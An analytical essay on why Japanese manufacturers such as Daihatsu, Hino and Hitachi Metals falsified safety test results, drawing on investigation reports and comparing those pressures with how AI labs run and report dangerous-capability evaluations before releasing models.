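# Why firms falsify safety test results, and how to protect AI capability tests from the same pressures

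## How safety tests work in Japanese industry and at AI labs

Falsifying a safety test means knowingly presenting a result that someone invented, altered, or obtained under conditions other than those stated. Over the past decade, investigators have found the practice at many well-known Japanese manufacturers, where it had often gone on for years. *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), an expert panel report from Japan's transport ministry, traces the vehicle cases from Mitsubishi Motors in 2016 through the truck maker Hino in 2022 to Toyota Industries and Daihatsu, two Toyota group companies, in 2023. After the 2023 cases, the ministry ordered 85 manufacturers of vehicles and parts to search their own records, and Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki all reported misconduct. Outside the car industry, Kobe Steel and Mitsubishi Electric falsified quality data on metals and electrical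 equipment.

Companies that build AI models now run safety tests too. They check, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they consider the results when making decisions about its release. Like a carmaker, an AI lab does most of this testing itself, before a launch it wants to go ahead. This similarity is a reason to study the two together, but it isn't evidence that any lab has falsified a result.

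### Type approval

Japanese law requires vehicles on public roads to meet national safety and environmental standards. In principle, the state checks each vehicle individually, but this makes little sense for a model built in thousands of identical copies. The maker of such a model can instead get type approval, which is government permission to mass-produce a vehicle or engine model based on tests of samples.

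The firm first designs the model, builds prototypes and puts them through the tests that regulations prescribe for crashes, braking, noise, exhaust and much else. An official examiner watches the witnessed tests, while the firm runs the company-run tests alone and submits the results on paper. One approval can involve both. For the hybrid versions of the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize, Daihatsu had to test sideways collisions with a pole on the left and right sides. An examiner witnessed the left-side test in July 2021, and Daihatsu was supposed to run the right-side test itself. Daihatsu's third-party committee found that it never ran that test, according to *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), the summary of the committee's investigation report. (A third-party committee is a panel of outside lawyers and experts that a Japanese company appoints to investigate its own misconduct and publish the findings.)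 Staff had neither the time nor a spare car, so they submitted a left-side result from an in-house test as the right-side result.

After testing, employees write up the raw measurements in a test report, copy the required figures into a test certificate, and send the certificate to the authorities with the application. A public body, the National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory, examines whether the model meets the standards. Once the state has approved the model, the maker may start mass production, on condition that it inspects every finished car itself. After approval, the transport ministry audits makers' quality control and measures the exhaust of diesel passenger cars on test tracks and ordinary roads. It can also withdraw an approval that a maker obtained dishonestly.

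The test conditions are very detailed, partly to support trade. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, member countries accept one another's approvals, which requires their crash tests to be equivalent. Japan applies all 43 of the agreement's regulations on passenger cars. With so many conditions, a firm can easily break one while building a sound car, and several of the Daihatsu cases are like this.

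The government sees a few samples and a lot of paperwork. When a company runs a test itself, the government sees only the paperwork, so it relies on the honesty of the people who fill it in.

### Quality certification

Much industrial testing involves no government permission. A railway company that buys air conditioners, for example, wants proof that they cool as promised. The sale may depend on meeting the customer's contract, an industrial standard, or the requirements for a private certifier's listing. Mitsubishi Electric's *Update on Investigation into Improper Quality Control Practices* (2021) reports breaches of all three.

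At the company's Nagasaki Works, staff tested the cooling of railcar air conditioners at ordinary factory temperature, although the Japanese Industrial Standard for the product, JIS E 6602, prescribes particular temperatures. The company shipped up to 73,986 units tested this way to 93 customers. Contracts with five customers specified temperatures for a heating test, but staff either ignored those temperatures or skipped the test. The electromagnetic switches made at the Kani plant had to match their listing by UL, an American firm that certifies products for safety. Some parts contained a different resin from the one UL had certified, and the plant used false diagrams to hide this from UL's regular inspectors. It shipped about 2.19 million such units between January 2013 and April 2021.

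Losing a private certification harms a firm less than losing type approval, without which a car model cannot go into mass production. The Kani switches lost their UL certification on May 15, 2021, and the plant resumed making them without it three days later. A customer can also waive a requirement, which a car buyer cannot do with a crash test. A railway industry standard from 2013 lets a manufacturer reuse an older model's test results if the customer agrees. Mitsubishi Electric had reused old results for 1,002 air compressors without asking the customers. Sometimes it is unclear what the firm had promised. Mitsubishi Electric could not confirm whether each of the air-conditioner contracts required the industrial standard.

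For all that, the offense is the same in both systems. The paper describes a test that nobody carried out in that form.

### Three types of falsification

Daihatsu's committee looked for cases in which employees had deliberately cheated to get a car through certification. It found 174 beyond those the company had already announced, the oldest from 1989, and sorted them by the point at which employees introduced the falsehood.

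In 28 cases, staff tampered with the test object or the equipment. In a side-impact test, the car's control unit should detect the crash and fire the airbags. For the Daihatsu Move in 2014, engineers had not finished developing that unit when the company-run test was due, so the testers fired the airbags with a timer and used the data in the application.

Far more often, in 143 cases, staff put false information in the certificate. For example, a 2015 headrest test for the Daihatsu Cast required figures from the driver's seat. Staff had tested only the passenger seat and had no time to test the other. They thought the two seats would perform similarly, so they entered false figures for the driver's side.

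The remaining three cases involved manipulated raw data. An examiner witnessed a frontal crash test of the Hijet truck in 1998, but testers still replaced the readings from the passenger dummy's head with readings from an earlier rehearsal and gave those to the examiner.

More than four in five of the cases were false statements in certificates. That share may be high partly because false certificates are easier to detect. An investigator can compare a certificate with the test report and see that the figures differ, but if someone skilfully alters the raw data, the two documents agree. The committee established three cases of manipulated data, and the true number may be higher.

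Test results can be falsified in this sense even when the product is good. In pedestrian-protection tests for the Copen, a small sports car, the impact speed exceeded the permitted range, which made the test harder. The car still did well enough, but a tester wrote a lower speed on the certificate to avoid explaining the excess to the examiners. The committee counted this as misconduct and left Daihatsu to determine separately whether the affected cars met the legal standards. The transport ministry's panel uses a similar definition, which also covers tests on a vehicle that differs from the production model.

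### How an AI lab tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out severe harm or give serious help with it, for example in biology or cyberattack. When a lab releases a model, it reports the results and its safety decisions in a system card. The biology chapter of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) is a good example of the whole process. Anthropic released the model in September 2026 to organizations in its trusted access programs. Everyone else gets the same model with stronger safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5.1.

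The work starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what with the system's help. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known type of weapon. The other concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new type and would normally have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

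Each threat model leads to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a lab's own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Labs publish their thresholds, the tests, and the consequences of the results in a safety framework. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two thresholds relevant here are CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic training to produce and use a known weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the missing specialist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had recently updated the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1, and as a precaution it treats its recent models as if they had. The open question for Mythos 5.1 was therefore whether it had crossed CB-2.

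Neither threshold is a number. A crash-test rule can limit the forces on a dummy's head, but no instrument measures whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so the lab has to choose relevant tests and interpret the results. Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Anthropic also used five automated tests and named a result for each that it would consider notable.

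| Automated test | Notable result | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (known weapons) | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images (known weapons) | At least the experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade the screening of orders (known weapons) | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
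| Prediction and design of RNA sequences (novel weapons) | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Reached |
| Prediction of whether altered virus shells will assemble (novel weapons) | Better than a standard protein model used on its own | Reached |

A score also depends on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A model with safeguards will refuse many questions about pathogens that it could answer, so Anthropic relied largely on an earlier "helpful-only" version, built without them, for the expert sessions and the tests on known weapons. The participants could also use web search and research tools. In the RNA test, the model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes.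 The 57 people were told to spend no more than two to three hours.

Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on four of the five automated tests, including both tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic regards the two novel-weapons tests as early indicators, because a model that could replace a specialist would do well on them, but so would many models that could not. It based its judgment mostly on the assessments of people who had worked with the model. The biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that its help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights at the level of a world-leading expert. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, proposed over-optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes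 that only an experienced person would catch.

Some of the evidence suggested that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. In the crop exercise, graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from the teams without them, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic answers that the specialists still had a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Although it found that the model did not cross the threshold, Anthropic also gave it stricter biology safeguards than its weaker models have.

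Two later models received the same verdict. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it had not crossed CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The passages he quotes don't indicate how many days would be too many.

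### Which result is convenient

A car that fails its safety test launches late, so the carmaker's testers have every reason to get the best possible performance out of it. When they cheat, they tend to modify the test car so that it performs better than the cars on sale. In the case that first exposed Daihatsu's problems, the committee found that testers had cut notches that the cars on sale didn't have into the back of the door trim, so that the trim would break without sharp edges in a side impact.

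A lab that wants to release a model usually needs the opposite result, a finding that the model did not reach a threshold, so a low score is convenient. Testers can easily get one by allowing the model too little time or too few attempts, leaving out a useful tool, or writing careless prompts. The lab can then publish every figure and condition truthfully. This involves none of the three types of falsification (tampering with equipment, misstating results and altering raw data), but readers may still be misled about what the model can do.

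Crossing a threshold need not stop a release. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but released it with automated filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can be exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model. A favorable finding often saves a lab the cost and inconvenience of such measures. That is a weaker temptation than the one a Daihatsu tester faced with a single prototype and a fixed sales date. It is also easier to give in to without noticing, since testers can put in too little effort because they are busy as well as by choice.

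Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this affected the verdict on Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post, independent analysts accept Anthropic's conclusion but suspect that the RNA test did not bring out the model's full ability. They point out that a million tokens cost about $50, while a scientist with the right skills earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The comparison is rough, and the analysts concede that they cannot be certain without more information. Anthropic's own results give some support to their suspicion. The model improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and graded reports on eight earlier attempts, although the old reports may account for the gain as much as the extra time does. Mythos 5.1 had already reached the notable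 level on this test, so a higher score might not have changed the verdict.

The expert sessions matter more because the verdict depended on them. Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version showed the disqualifying weaknesses somewhat more strongly than the finished model does. It saw similar weaknesses in the finished model and considers the findings relevant, but says the problem modestly lowers its confidence. Using the helpful-only version removed refusals as an obstacle to a fair test, but may have introduced another obstacle. Nothing suggests this was intentional, and Anthropic disclosed the problem, but the error does favor release.

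Labs also face pressure in the other direction, because they sell capability, including in biology. Reviewers had found one of Anthropic's models short of new ideas, yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented that model's research abilities as an early glimpse of how AI will contribute to science. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics, and invited biomedical research organizations to apply for access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reflects both interests. It has a chapter on beneficial capabilities, with sections on medicinal chemistry and genomics, and another on dangerous ones, with tests in virology and protein function.

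A lab that made its model look weak at biology would therefore be underselling its own product, and customers would soon find out that the model was better than advertised. This must discourage labs from crudely understating a model's general scientific skill. It gives less protection on the question that decides CB-2, which is whether the model can replace a weapons specialist. A drug company will notice if a model is good at designing proteins, but no legitimate customer will ever test it as a substitute for a weapons specialist. A lab can also spend weeks getting the best out of a model for a launch announcement and only a few hours on a threshold test, and describe both accurately.

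## Finding the causes in the investigation reports

Most of what outsiders know about the causes of these frauds comes from investigations that the manufacturers commissioned. The investigators worked in different industries and years but named many of the same causes. Anyone applying their findings to AI labs needs to know how the investigators reached them and whether another explanation fits the facts equally well.

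### How third-party committees work

No law requires a Japanese company to appoint a third-party committee. A company usually does so when its own managers cannot credibly investigate, often because they may be involved. The company chooses the members, mostly lawyers, and hires and pays them under contract. Fukui (2021), in *Third-Party Committees and the De Facto Power of Soft Law*, knows of no parallel in other countries. A committee has only as much power as management grants it, and the company can ignore its recommendations, though Fukui notes that many companies follow them faithfully.

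The nearest thing to a rulebook for these committees is a guideline that the Japan Federation of Bar Associations issued in July 2010. A month later, the lawyer Tadashi Kunihiro (2010) presented it to Japan's financial regulators in a talk, *第三者委員会と資本市場の規律*, that included a section on the many problems of existing committees. Under the guideline, every member must be independent of the company. The members investigate on behalf of all stakeholders, such as shareholders, customers and employees, and publish what they find. They alone write the report and may not show it to the company in advance. Lawyers on the committee normally charge by the hour, so their fee does not depend on the conclusion.

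Companies can choose a less strict form of inquiry. One television station announced an inquiry led by outside lawyers but reportedly avoided calling it a "third-party committee", and NLI Research Institute (2025) then explained the difference. An internal committee works for the president or the board, even if outsiders sit on it, and the company decides how much of the report to publish. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2026) says that in many large cases, especially those in which people suspect management, stakeholders would still accept only a committee that follows the guideline's model.

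Some companies switch from one form to the other. Kaketsuken, a maker of blood products, began in July 2015 with an internal committee that included one outside lawyer. This committee found that the firm had been making its products by unapproved methods. In September, *第三者委員会の設置について* (Kaketsuken, 2015) announced a new committee made up entirely of outsiders, which would follow the guideline.

Hitachi Metals, a maker of magnets and specialty steel, kept more control. In 2020 it appointed a committee of three lawyers from the firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, assisted by 54 others from the firm. The committee reported to the company, which then wrote the public version, Hitachi Metals' *調査報告書* (2021). Hitachi Metals said it did not publish the full findings because they contained confidential information about individuals and customers, and because doing so might have forfeited attorney-client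 privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court proceedings in the United States and elsewhere. Both reasons are respectable, but the arrangement let the company edit the findings about itself.

Fukui does not think that complete independence is possible, or always desirable. A panel of outsiders may struggle to get employees to cooperate, and an insider can sometimes help it dig deeper. The case for outsiders is that people who have followed a practice for years are poor judges of whether it is acceptable. In an April 2025 newsletter, Hiroshi Kimeda of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi described a lively debate about third-party committees and called for more attention to what they can do in particular cases.

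### How thoroughly the committees looked

A committee cannot compel anyone to testify. Its members read the documents the company hands over, interview employees, search email and other electronic files, send questionnaires and set up hotlines.

Within those limits, the main investigations were substantial. Hino's special investigation committee held 243 interviews with 101 people in less than five months, according to its *調査報告書の概要* (2022). Daihatsu's committee held 327 interviews with 147 people in about seven months and searched the electronic data of 37 people. At Kanadevia, an engineering group formerly called Hitachi Zosen, investigators held about 420 interviews with about 280 people for just one part of their work, according to Kanadevia's *Notice of Inappropriate Conduct in Businesses Other than the Marine Engine Business* (2025).

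The surveys differed much more than the interviews. At Daihatsu, 3,642 of 3,696 people (98.5 percent) answered, compared with 2,084 people (about 22.6 percent) at Hino. The Hino employees who did not answer may have had the most to hide or fear, so the survey is a poor guide to how many people knew. Daihatsu's response rate is better, although employees who feel obliged to answer may do so cautiously.

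The committees' expertise also varied. The chair of Daihatsu's committee was a former head of the Tokyo District Court, and another member had headed a technical safety department at the transport ministry. That member understood vehicle regulation better than most lawyers, but was not an obvious choice to criticize the ministry's own checks. Kanadevia's committee had two technical advisers for its work on marine engines and none for the group's other businesses. The committee did not assess whether the misconduct had made any product unsafe.

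### Kanadevia

The Kanadevia case is one of the most recent outside the car industry, and its investigators met open resistance. In July 2024 the group announced that two subsidiaries in its marine engine business had falsified measurements, including fuel consumption and exhaust. Twelve days later it appointed a committee. To find out whether the problem went further, the committee proposed comparing raw data with the documents customers had received. Kanadevia's own staff made the comparison on the committee's instructions, and the committee and an accounting firm checked their work.

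Senior managers asked every site to cooperate, but employees at some sites deliberately destroyed evidence. The committee responded with further interviews and another questionnaire. Other sites no longer had their raw data because the group had no common rule about keeping it. Staff at two of the businesses had been free to throw raw data away, and the committee thought this had contributed to the misconduct.

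By April 2025 the investigators had established misconduct at two works and three subsidiaries, in businesses that included bridges, water treatment and waste incineration. It had lasted from several years to more than a decade. Kanadevia concluded that it had become "almost routine behavior" among some of the people working there.

Head office had several chances to discover the falsification. Its lawyers taught new employees about quality scandals at other companies, but nobody checked whether the same thing was happening at Kanadevia. Internal auditors reviewed quality control mainly to keep the cost of defects from rising, and never sampled test results for signs of falsification. The group's compliance committee discussed quality compliance once a year, for about two hours. The subsidiary that manages waste incineration plants had reported similar misconduct to the parent company some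 years earlier. Some of the practices that investigators found in 2024 and 2025 were already happening then, but head office did not tell the subsidiary to look for similar cases.

Kanadevia wrote its published report itself, as Hitachi Metals had done. The report is unflattering, so a company that controls the text doesn't always whitewash its conduct, but readers still cannot tell what Kanadevia left out.

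### The transport ministry's synthesis

The transport ministry's panel tried to combine the separate explanations for the car industry. It met nine times in 2024 and published its conclusions that December.

The panel traced the problem to executives who did not understand type approval or see that employees might cheat to obtain it, and so did not build an organization that could prevent cheating. The development, testing and certification departments had no clear division of responsibility and no proper way to verify that a test complied with the law. Schedules left too little time for certification, and when earlier work ran late, nobody moved the later dates, so the certification tests had even less time. There were too few people, facilities and written procedures, and too little training. Managers and other departments did not check the work, auditors did not look for fraud, and companies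 did little to encourage employees to report it.

The panel found no case in which managers initiated the cheating, for example by ordering it. According to the panel, the engineers could not easily raise problems with their superiors and knew that everyone regarded the sales date as fixed, so they cheated to get the work done.

The panel built its list largely from the companies' own reports, so the list does not independently confirm them. It began with the causes that Toyota Industries and Daihatsu had given for their misconduct, added those found at Toyota, and sorted them into groups. It gave no similar breakdown for Mazda, Yamaha, Honda or Suzuki. The panel's own contribution was mainly to rank the causes, and it identified executives' ignorance as the root cause.

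### Which causes recur

The table below compares the causes given for six companies. The entries for Toyota Industries and Toyota come from the ministry panel, and those for Kanadevia from its group-wide findings. "In part" marks a related but narrower problem. A dash means only that the investigators did not list the cause.

| Cause | Daihatsu | Hino | Toyota Industries | Toyota | Hitachi Metals | Kanadevia |
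|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from schedules, orders or targets | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Rule-breaking seen as harmless or routine | Yes | – | In part | – | Yes | Yes |
| Checkers not independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Weak audit or monitoring | Yes | In part | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Poor knowledge of rules, or missing procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
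| Executives out of touch with testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Too few people | Yes | In part | – | Yes | – | In part |

Weak independence is one of the most common findings. A tester or checker is independent if nobody who wants a particular result controls their work, pay or career. At Hino, one department handled both engine development and certification. Quality staff at Hitachi Metals belonged to the business divisions whose products they checked, and quality staff at Kanadevia worked under the heads of business divisions or individual factories.

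Employees at carmakers were under pressure to meet launch dates. At Hitachi Metals, the pressure came from orders the company had accepted without properly checking whether its plants could make the product to the agreed specification. Employees then had to meet delivery dates with products that sometimes fell short of that specification.

Hitachi Metals also separated the causes that started the misconduct from those that kept it going, a distinction that is useful for the other cases. Unrealistic orders and pressure to deliver helped start it. It then continued for decades, in some products from about the 1980s. Some executives at headquarters and the plants knew and approved, and some of the company's software let people rewrite test results, so employees had little reason to see the practice as wrong. Anyone who did faced another difficulty, because each year that passed increased the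 harm a confession would do to the company and its customers. By 2021 the company had 1,747 affected customers, 9.4 percent of the total.

Sociologists call part of this process normalized deviance, in which people repeatedly break a rule, see no harm come of it, and gradually treat breaking it as acceptable. It is better at explaining why a fraud continues than why it starts. Pressure better explains the start, and checkers' weak independence helps explain both, because an independent checker could have refused the first false certificate or any later one.

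### Problems with the inference

Every company in the table had cheated. Nobody did a similar investigation of firms that faced the same pressure and stayed honest, so we cannot tell from the reports how much the pressure mattered. Suppose nine in ten manufacturers work to tight schedules. Then about nine in ten of the dishonest ones will too, even if schedules have nothing to do with fraud. Likewise, if all AI labs are in a hurry to release models, hurry alone will not distinguish an honest lab from a dishonest one.

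The panel could have used the ministry's survey of 85 firms to compare firms with and without misconduct, but it looked for causes only among those with misconduct. The comparison would have been imperfect, because a company's report that it found no misconduct is weak evidence of honesty. Toyota told the ministry in July 2024 that it had found no further misconduct, but inspectors then found misconduct on seven more models.

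Changes over time within one company offer a partial substitute. Daihatsu's cases became more frequent from 2014, and the committee linked the increase to the company's drive to develop cars faster. This is better evidence than a list of causes, since the company stayed the same while the pressure rose. But from 2013, a single department ran many of the crash tests, wrote the reports on them and prepared the certificates. The increase could reflect greater pressure, weaker checking or both. Older frauds may also have left fewer traces for investigators to find.

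Companies also hire the committees that investigate them, which could bias the reports in the companies' favor. Daihatsu's committee nonetheless put the blame first on executives and described the employees who cheated as victims of management. A bias toward what documents can prove is more likely. Investigators can use documents to prove that an engineer entered a false figure, but it is much harder to prove that a manager hinted at it in a corridor, especially if they cannot compel anyone to talk. The finding that managers did not order fraud is therefore less reliable than the finding that engineers committed it.

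An engineer who has falsified a certificate will prefer to talk about an impossible schedule than admit they did it for convenience, so the evidence for weak independence is more solid than the evidence for pressure. Investigators can establish who reported to whom from an organization chart, without relying on anyone's account of their own motives.

Some of the agreement between reports may also come from how the committees investigate. The bar federation's guideline directs committees to examine internal controls, compliance, governance and corporate culture as well as the facts. Investigators who look for weaknesses in those four areas will nearly always find some. In a July 2025 newsletter, Kimeda observed that committees now commonly trace misconduct to organizational culture. They may do so because the scandals share that cause, but also because lawyers have learned to write reports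 this way.

### Ignorance, detailed rules and weak deterrence

Ignorance explains only part of the misconduct. Daihatsu's committee found that some employees had inherited dubious methods and repeated them without clearly understanding that they were illegal, and poor knowledge appears in nearly every column of the table. But ignorance cannot explain why someone enters a measurement that nobody took, because an engineer can know this is false without having studied vehicle regulations. It accounts better for the executives, who could not ask sensible questions about work they did not understand, and for the employees who assumed that a technically sound car must also be a legal one.

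The rules may be so detailed that engineers come to see some of the conditions as formalities. The ministry panel defended the detail, arguing that if Japan relaxed its rules alone, other countries might reject its approvals. But excessive regulation cannot explain what happened at Hitachi Metals, where employees broke specifications that the company had agreed with its customers. It would explain even less at an AI lab that chooses its own tests and thresholds. Such a lab can still create the same problem by promising more than its staff can deliver, as Hitachi Metals did.

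Weak deterrence is harder to rule out as a cause. The government tightened its rules and added penalties after scandals in 2016, 2017 and 2022, but the frauds continued. Penalties may not work on people who feel they have no choice, or the employees may not have expected to be caught. They had good reason to think they would get away with it, since misconduct at Daihatsu went back to 1989 and at Hitachi Metals to about the 1980s. A heavy penalty deters little if people are unlikely to be caught, and these employees were unlikely to be caught largely because nobody independent compared the certificates with the data. On this reading, weak deterrence is mostly the same problem as weak independence.

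### National culture, Volkswagen and Grenfell Tower

So many of these cases are Japanese that national culture is a possible explanation, and the investigators give it some support. Hino's committee described a company in which people could not tell their superiors that a task was impossible. The ministry panel mentioned obedience to orders from above. It also suspected that companies had relied so heavily on a traditional Japanese strength, trusting the shop floor to improve its own work, that managers no longer knew what was happening there.

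Culture in this sense may be too broad a category even within one company. Kanadevia found that its sites had developed their own cultures, and that some sites ignored or reinterpreted requests from head office. The better test of the cultural explanation is whether companies in other countries have also falsified test results.

Volkswagen did it on a much larger scale. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could recognize an official emissions test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In its January 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted how this began. Around 2006, supervisors realized that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American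 limits and attract enough buyers, so they had engineers develop the software. When some employees objected, a manager decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Employees later destroyed documents, as some did at Kanadevia.

The second test is the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, which killed 72 people in June 2017. The building's outer walls had recently received new cladding and insulation. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that manufacturers of these products had been systematically dishonest. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it added to the test wall and did not mention in its marketing. Kingspan, an Irish company, kept relying on a 2005 fire test of its insulation after changing the product. Arconic's French subsidiary knew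 that its cladding panels burned far worse when installed in one of the two standard ways, and hid this from the market. Arconic denies that it misled anyone.

These cases show that firms outside Japan falsify tests too, and by similar methods. Celotex altered the test object, as Daihatsu's testers did with the door trim, and Kingspan presented a result from a different product than the one it was selling. Volkswagen and Hitachi Metals had both made commercial commitments that their engineers could not meet honestly.

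One clear difference is that managers directed the fraud at Volkswagen, while the ministry panel found no carmaker in Japan where they had done so. Culture may well explain part of this, if Japanese employees are quicker to solve a superior's problem without being asked. The investigators' powers could also explain some of it, because American prosecutors and the Grenfell inquiry could compel people to produce documents and give evidence, and a third-party committee cannot. The Japanese cases also vary, since executives at Hitachi Metals knew about the misconduct and let it continue.

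The Grenfell inquiry also criticized the organizations that were supposed to catch the manufacturers' misconduct. The Building Research Establishment, which carried out the fire tests, had once been a government body but now sold its services to industry. The inquiry found that in some cases the Establishment had wanted to accommodate existing customers at the expense of rigor. The British Board of Agrément, which issued certificates for building products, was similarly willing to please the firms that paid for them. Both bodies were separate from the manufacturers, so neither had a boss who needed the product to pass, but both had clients who could go elsewhere.

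## Giving tests enough time and resources

Most of the investigators blamed a shortage of time, but few could trace how a schedule led to a false certificate. Daihatsu's committee, which could, questioned thousands of employees and compared their accounts with the records of individual tests. The case is therefore good evidence of how a schedule with no slack affects the people who do the last steps.

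### Short development at Daihatsu

Daihatsu specializes in very small, cheap cars, and for years it struggled to earn money on them. From 2007, under a chairman who had come from Toyota, it tried to make them profitable, partly by developing each model faster to save labor and money. This approach seemed to work with the Mira e:S, which went on sale in September 2011. The car matched the fuel economy of a hybrid at a lower price, and Daihatsu had developed it in far less time than its earlier cars. Short development became the company's selling point, and managers wanted later projects to be even faster.

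They did not add enough staff to match. Between 2012 and 2016 the development division took on more models than it had staff for. The office that prepared certification applications shrank to 43 percent of its 2009 size by 2015, and had recovered only to about 70 percent by 2021. After Toyota took full ownership in August 2016, Daihatsu also did more work on cars for Toyota's overseas factories. In its *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), Toyota expressed regret that the models it had ordered since 2013 may have been a burden on Daihatsu.

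Daihatsu's planners assumed that every stage of development would succeed, and left no time to fix problems. Employees treated the schedule as fixed. One executive told the committee that even people at his level thought only top management could change it. But the early stages often ran late. Stylists took their time because a car's looks sell it, and design faults forced engineers to redo parts. The sales date didn't move, so each delay cut the time left for the last stage, the certification tests. (Toyota Industries also planned backward from its launch dates.) Colleagues elsewhere in Daihatsu took passing these tests for granted.

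A crash test also destroys the car. Daihatsu built few prototypes to save money, so its testers often had only one attempt.

The committee gave employees a list of possible causes and let them choose several. Tight schedules were the most common choice (79.9 percent), followed by pressure to meet published launch dates (69.6 percent) and too few people (57.4 percent). Only 23.1 percent chose a shortage of test cars, and 10.3 percent a disregard for safety. Most respondents had never run a certification test, and overworked staff have their own reasons to blame the schedule, so the figures are better evidence of how the whole division felt about its deadlines than of why a particular tester cheated.

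Employees could in theory have asked for more time, but those who did seldom got it. Several said that managers responded by asking employees why they were late, how they would catch up and what they proposed to do about it, and that answering took hours they needed for the work itself.

### Three certification tests

Daihatsu submitted a left-side test result as a right-side result after an honest mistake. The company had provided two cars for the pole tests on the hybrid Rocky and Raize. Testers were to use one for the company-run right-side test, which also served as a rehearsal, and the other for the left-side test in front of the examiner. In June 2021 they crashed the first car on the left side instead, and the person preparing the certificate noticed only after the second car had been crashed too. Daihatsu could have fixed the error with one more prototype and the days needed to crash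 it. It didn't run the right-side test until May 2023, and by then it had sold 78,440 of the cars on a false certificate. The transport ministry announced the company's finding that the cars met the standard.

The timer-fired airbags came from a more basic flaw in the test plan. Engineers need data from crashes of a new model to set up its airbag control unit. To save cars and time, Daihatsu sometimes used a single crash both to collect this data and as the company-run certification test. But the certification test required a finished control unit, which the engineers could not complete without data from that crash. Staff got around this by firing the airbags with timers in five tests between 2014 and 2019, on the Move, the Cast and a small truck sold under three names. They assumed that the unit would work by the time mass production began, and they may well have been right, but a certification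 test is supposed to check that assumption.

The testers who notched the door trim were afraid of failing. The side-impact rule forbids interior parts from breaking in a way that leaves dangerous sharp edges, but it sets no measurable limit, so nobody could be certain beforehand that a car would pass. Between March 2022 and April 2023, testers cut the trim for seven tests on four models. Before the last of these, a trial had suggested that the car would probably pass with uncut trim, and the testers had heard that someone had reported the practice. They put normal trim back for the examiner's inspection, then cut it again before the test the next day.

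The committee took this as a sign of how intense the pressure was. Pressure can explain why the testers wanted to cheat, but their planning around an inspection is at least as good a sign that they knew they were breaking the rules.

Daihatsu announced the door-trim fraud on April 28, 2023. Eleven days later, its staff ran a pole test on another new model. They had to pull on a rear door with a force of at least 400 newtons to confirm that it stayed shut, but somebody operated the door first and spoiled the check. The announcement had not led to more time or another car for testing, and there was no time to repeat the test. The employee who wrote the certificate recorded a pass because the other side of the car had passed. This employee knew about the announcement but did not connect it with a different test.

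Most of the employees' guesses about safety were correct. The ministry finished its own checks in June 2024 and found that 42 of the 45 models met the standards. The other three were versions of the small truck from the airbag cases, whose approvals the ministry had already revoked. They failed the standard on fuel leaks in a rear collision. An experienced engineer's confidence is some evidence that a model is safe, but three failures in 45 models are too many for it to replace a test.

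### The warning in 2020

Daihatsu's management had heard for years that the schedule was too tight. From 2014 the company surveyed its developers every year on their attitude to quality, and in the first year many answered that deadlines and costs came before quality. The heads of two departments saw the results, but apparently no one above them did.

The company's chairman, president and vice president did receive a clearer warning. In 2019 and 2020, staff found several errors in certification documents. The product planning department and the certification office looked for the cause and found that the cars they tested did not include every late design change. At meetings in August 2020 and January 2021, they told the three executives that including every change would require a longer schedule.

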